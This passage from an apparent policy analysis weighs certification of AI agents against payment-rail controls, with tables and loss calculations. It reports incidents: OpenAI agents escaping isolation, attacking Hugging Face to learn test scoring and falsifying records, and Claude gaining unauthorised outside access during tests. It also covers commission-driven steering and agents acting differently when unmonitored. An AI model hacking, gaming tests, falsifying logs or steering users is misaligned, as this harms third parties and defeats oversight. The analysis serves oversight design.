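The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was far more serious. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's software scored their test, which accidentally included impossible tasks. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report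 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In June, the assessor METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of several models used in the July experiments, cheated frequently. This was part of the problem, but METR's time-horizon tests measure how well an agent completes separate tasks, whereas the July attack resulted from hundreds of agents sharing what they had learned.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Developers should therefore keep logs where agents can't alter them. A bank's record of a payment is safer from alteration, but a bank would have had nothing to record in this case.

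The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

Assessors can find this kind of behaviour in a few test runs when it is common. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. The exercise ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

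The test itself caused the harm. The Institute no longer enables internet access by default for such tests. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. These precautions are sensible, but they give assessors less realistic evidence of how agents behave on the web. Assessors can build imitation websites, though an agent may recognise them as fakes.

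Finding incidents afterwards is also difficult, even for a company that holds all the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Preparing for METR's review had thus helped before METR read anything. A much wider search, which started with about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

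Better containment would have prevented some of these incidents. In Anthropic's four cases, a test environment that should have been offline was mistakenly connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents communicated through an internal system that did not isolate its users from one another. Both cases lacked a built-in control on the network where the agents ran, rather than on a public rail. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable.

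Chan and colleagues argue that restricting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do. A payment operator can set these restrictions for everyone on its network at once. On the open web, each website owner has to decide what unidentified visitors may do, and many won't have the time or skill to decide well.

### Steering between lenders or benefits

There is little evidence yet on how often agents steer people unfairly, but commissions create an incentive to do it. Suppose an agent recommends a one-year loan of Rs 100,000 at 14% from a lender that pays it a commission, when the borrower could have had one at 12%. If the borrower repays everything at the end of the year, the steering costs them Rs 2,000 in extra interest. Neither the account aggregator nor UPI would catch this, because the consent and the payment would both be valid.

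Even with totals for every lender, a rail operator would struggle to prove that an agent was steering users toward one of them. If 80% of the agent's users borrow from one lender, that lender may be the cheapest. The rail has no record of offers that the agent never showed users.

An assessor has the clearest advantage in detecting biased recommendations. The assessor can submit the same fictional applications twice, changing only whether a lender pays commission, and compare the results. If the commission raises that lender's share of recommendations from 50% to 60%, about 390 applications with the commission and 390 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Steering of this kind is much easier to find than a fault that occurs once in 100,000 orders, because it affects so many decisions. The assessor can also change the applicant's name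 or sex to look for discrimination.

Reid and colleagues suggest telling an agent in some tests that nobody is monitoring it, while keeping everything else the same. If its recommendations change, the assessor has good reason to distrust the agent's normal results.

A developer may also steer people by accident. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that picks a product comparison tool from a public directory without knowing that the tool is biased. AI systems now write many such tools. According to UK AI Security Institute research that they cite, 6% of the servers that provide tools to agents showed signs of AI authorship in early 2025, and 62% did a year later.

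An agent that helps families claim benefits could harm them by not mentioning a scheme, for example because the application is long. No request would then reach the shared infrastructure, and the family might never learn what it missed. An assessor could test for this by creating fictional families whose entitlements are known and counting the schemes the agent overlooks.

Even a good test would leave several problems. A developer could sign a commission deal the week after the test, and people may disagree about whether it is unfair to prefer a lender that charges more but pays out faster. A regulator could require developers to disclose commissions and to record the options their agents rejected. It could then check a sample of real recommendations, though this would somewhat reduce the borrowers' privacy.

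| Case | What the rail would detect | What an assessor could find beforehand | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending beyond the mandate | The excess payment, which it can refuse | Design faults, such as failing to check for a new limit | Deals agreed before payment; payments by another route |
| Planted text, purchase within the mandate | Nothing at the time; a pattern of payments after complaints | Weakness to known attacks; unsafe design | New attacks and false claims |
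| Same error in many agents | A jump in spending or a shift in the average | Faults that appear in ordinary tests | Rare triggers; harm from agents that each work properly |
| Action on the open web | Nothing | Common tendencies to ignore restrictions | Rare or collective behaviour; weak containment |
| Unfair steering | Very little | Bias in paired tests | Later commission deals; disputes about what is fair |

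### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example, suppose 2% of one million agents are faulty, and each faulty agent attempts one payment over its limit and one bad purchase within its mandate. Suppose also that certification cuts the share of faulty agents to 0.5%, while the payment rail stops 90% of the over-limit payments but none of the bad purchases.

The number of errors that get through is *N* × *f* × (1 − *s*), where *N* is the number of agents, *f* is the share that are faulty and *s* is the share of errors that the rail stops. With both checks, 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 500 over-limit errors get through. The last column of the table assumes that each over-limit error costs Rs 50,000 and each error within the mandate Rs 2,000.

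| Checks in place | Over-limit errors | Errors within the mandate | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20,000 | 20,000 | Rs 1,040 million |
| Certification only | 5,000 | 5,000 | Rs 260 million |
| Rail only | 2,000 | 20,000 | Rs 140 million |
| Both | 500 | 5,000 | Rs 35 million |

Certification alone lets through fewer errors than the rail alone (10,000 against 22,000), but the losses are almost twice as large because the rail stops most of the expensive errors. The ranking would change if bad purchases within the mandate cost more, as they might for an agent that chooses loans.

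The assumption about certification is generous, because it requires assessors to find three quarters of the faulty agents and somebody to then repair those agents or keep them out. If certification works this well, the rail would prevent more over-limit payments than certification only if it stopped more than 75% of them.

### When both checks miss the same agents

The figure of 500 also depends on the two checks failing independently. Certification misses a quarter of the 20,000 faulty agents, and the rail is assumed to miss a tenth of those, the same share as of any other group. But the agents that assessors miss may also be unusually hard for the rail to stop.

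Used alone, the rail misses 2,000 agents and certification misses 5,000. If all 2,000 are among the 5,000, then 2,000 over-limit errors get through even with both checks, and certification adds no protection against this harm. If the two groups don't overlap, none get through.

Between those extremes, let *a* be the share that certification misses, *b* the share that the rail misses and *r* the correlation between the two failures. The share that both miss is then

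*ab* + *r*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

With *a* = 0.25, *b* = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 6.4%, or nearly 1,280 agents instead of 500.

The two approaches will probably miss some of the same harms. If an assessor tests only payments through UPI, both checks will miss an agent that switches to a card when UPI refuses it. An agent that recognises a test and behaves well might also be able to pose as its user on the payment rail. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and falsified some of their records, so one group of capable agents can get past more than one safeguard.

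The average is also misleading when agents share a model. Suppose all one million agents run on the same model, and certification leaves a 0.5% chance that the model is faulty. Suppose also that the rail has a 10% chance of containing a loophole that lets all the model's over-limit payments through. If these chances are independent, the expected number of errors is still 500, but there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of a million errors at once, and otherwise there are none.

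NPCI could also increase the damage by giving certified agents higher spending limits. Higher limits would encourage developers to get certified, but they would let a faulty agent that had passed the test spend more. NPCI could instead start newly certified agents on the ordinary limits and raise them gradually after some months of payments without problems.

Assessors can reduce the overlap by spending less time on whether an agent respects a cap that UPI already enforces, and more on what UPI misses, such as what the agent does after a refusal, how it handles planted text and whether commissions affect its advice. NPCI could help by telling assessors which certified agents later caused losses and how those payments passed its checks.
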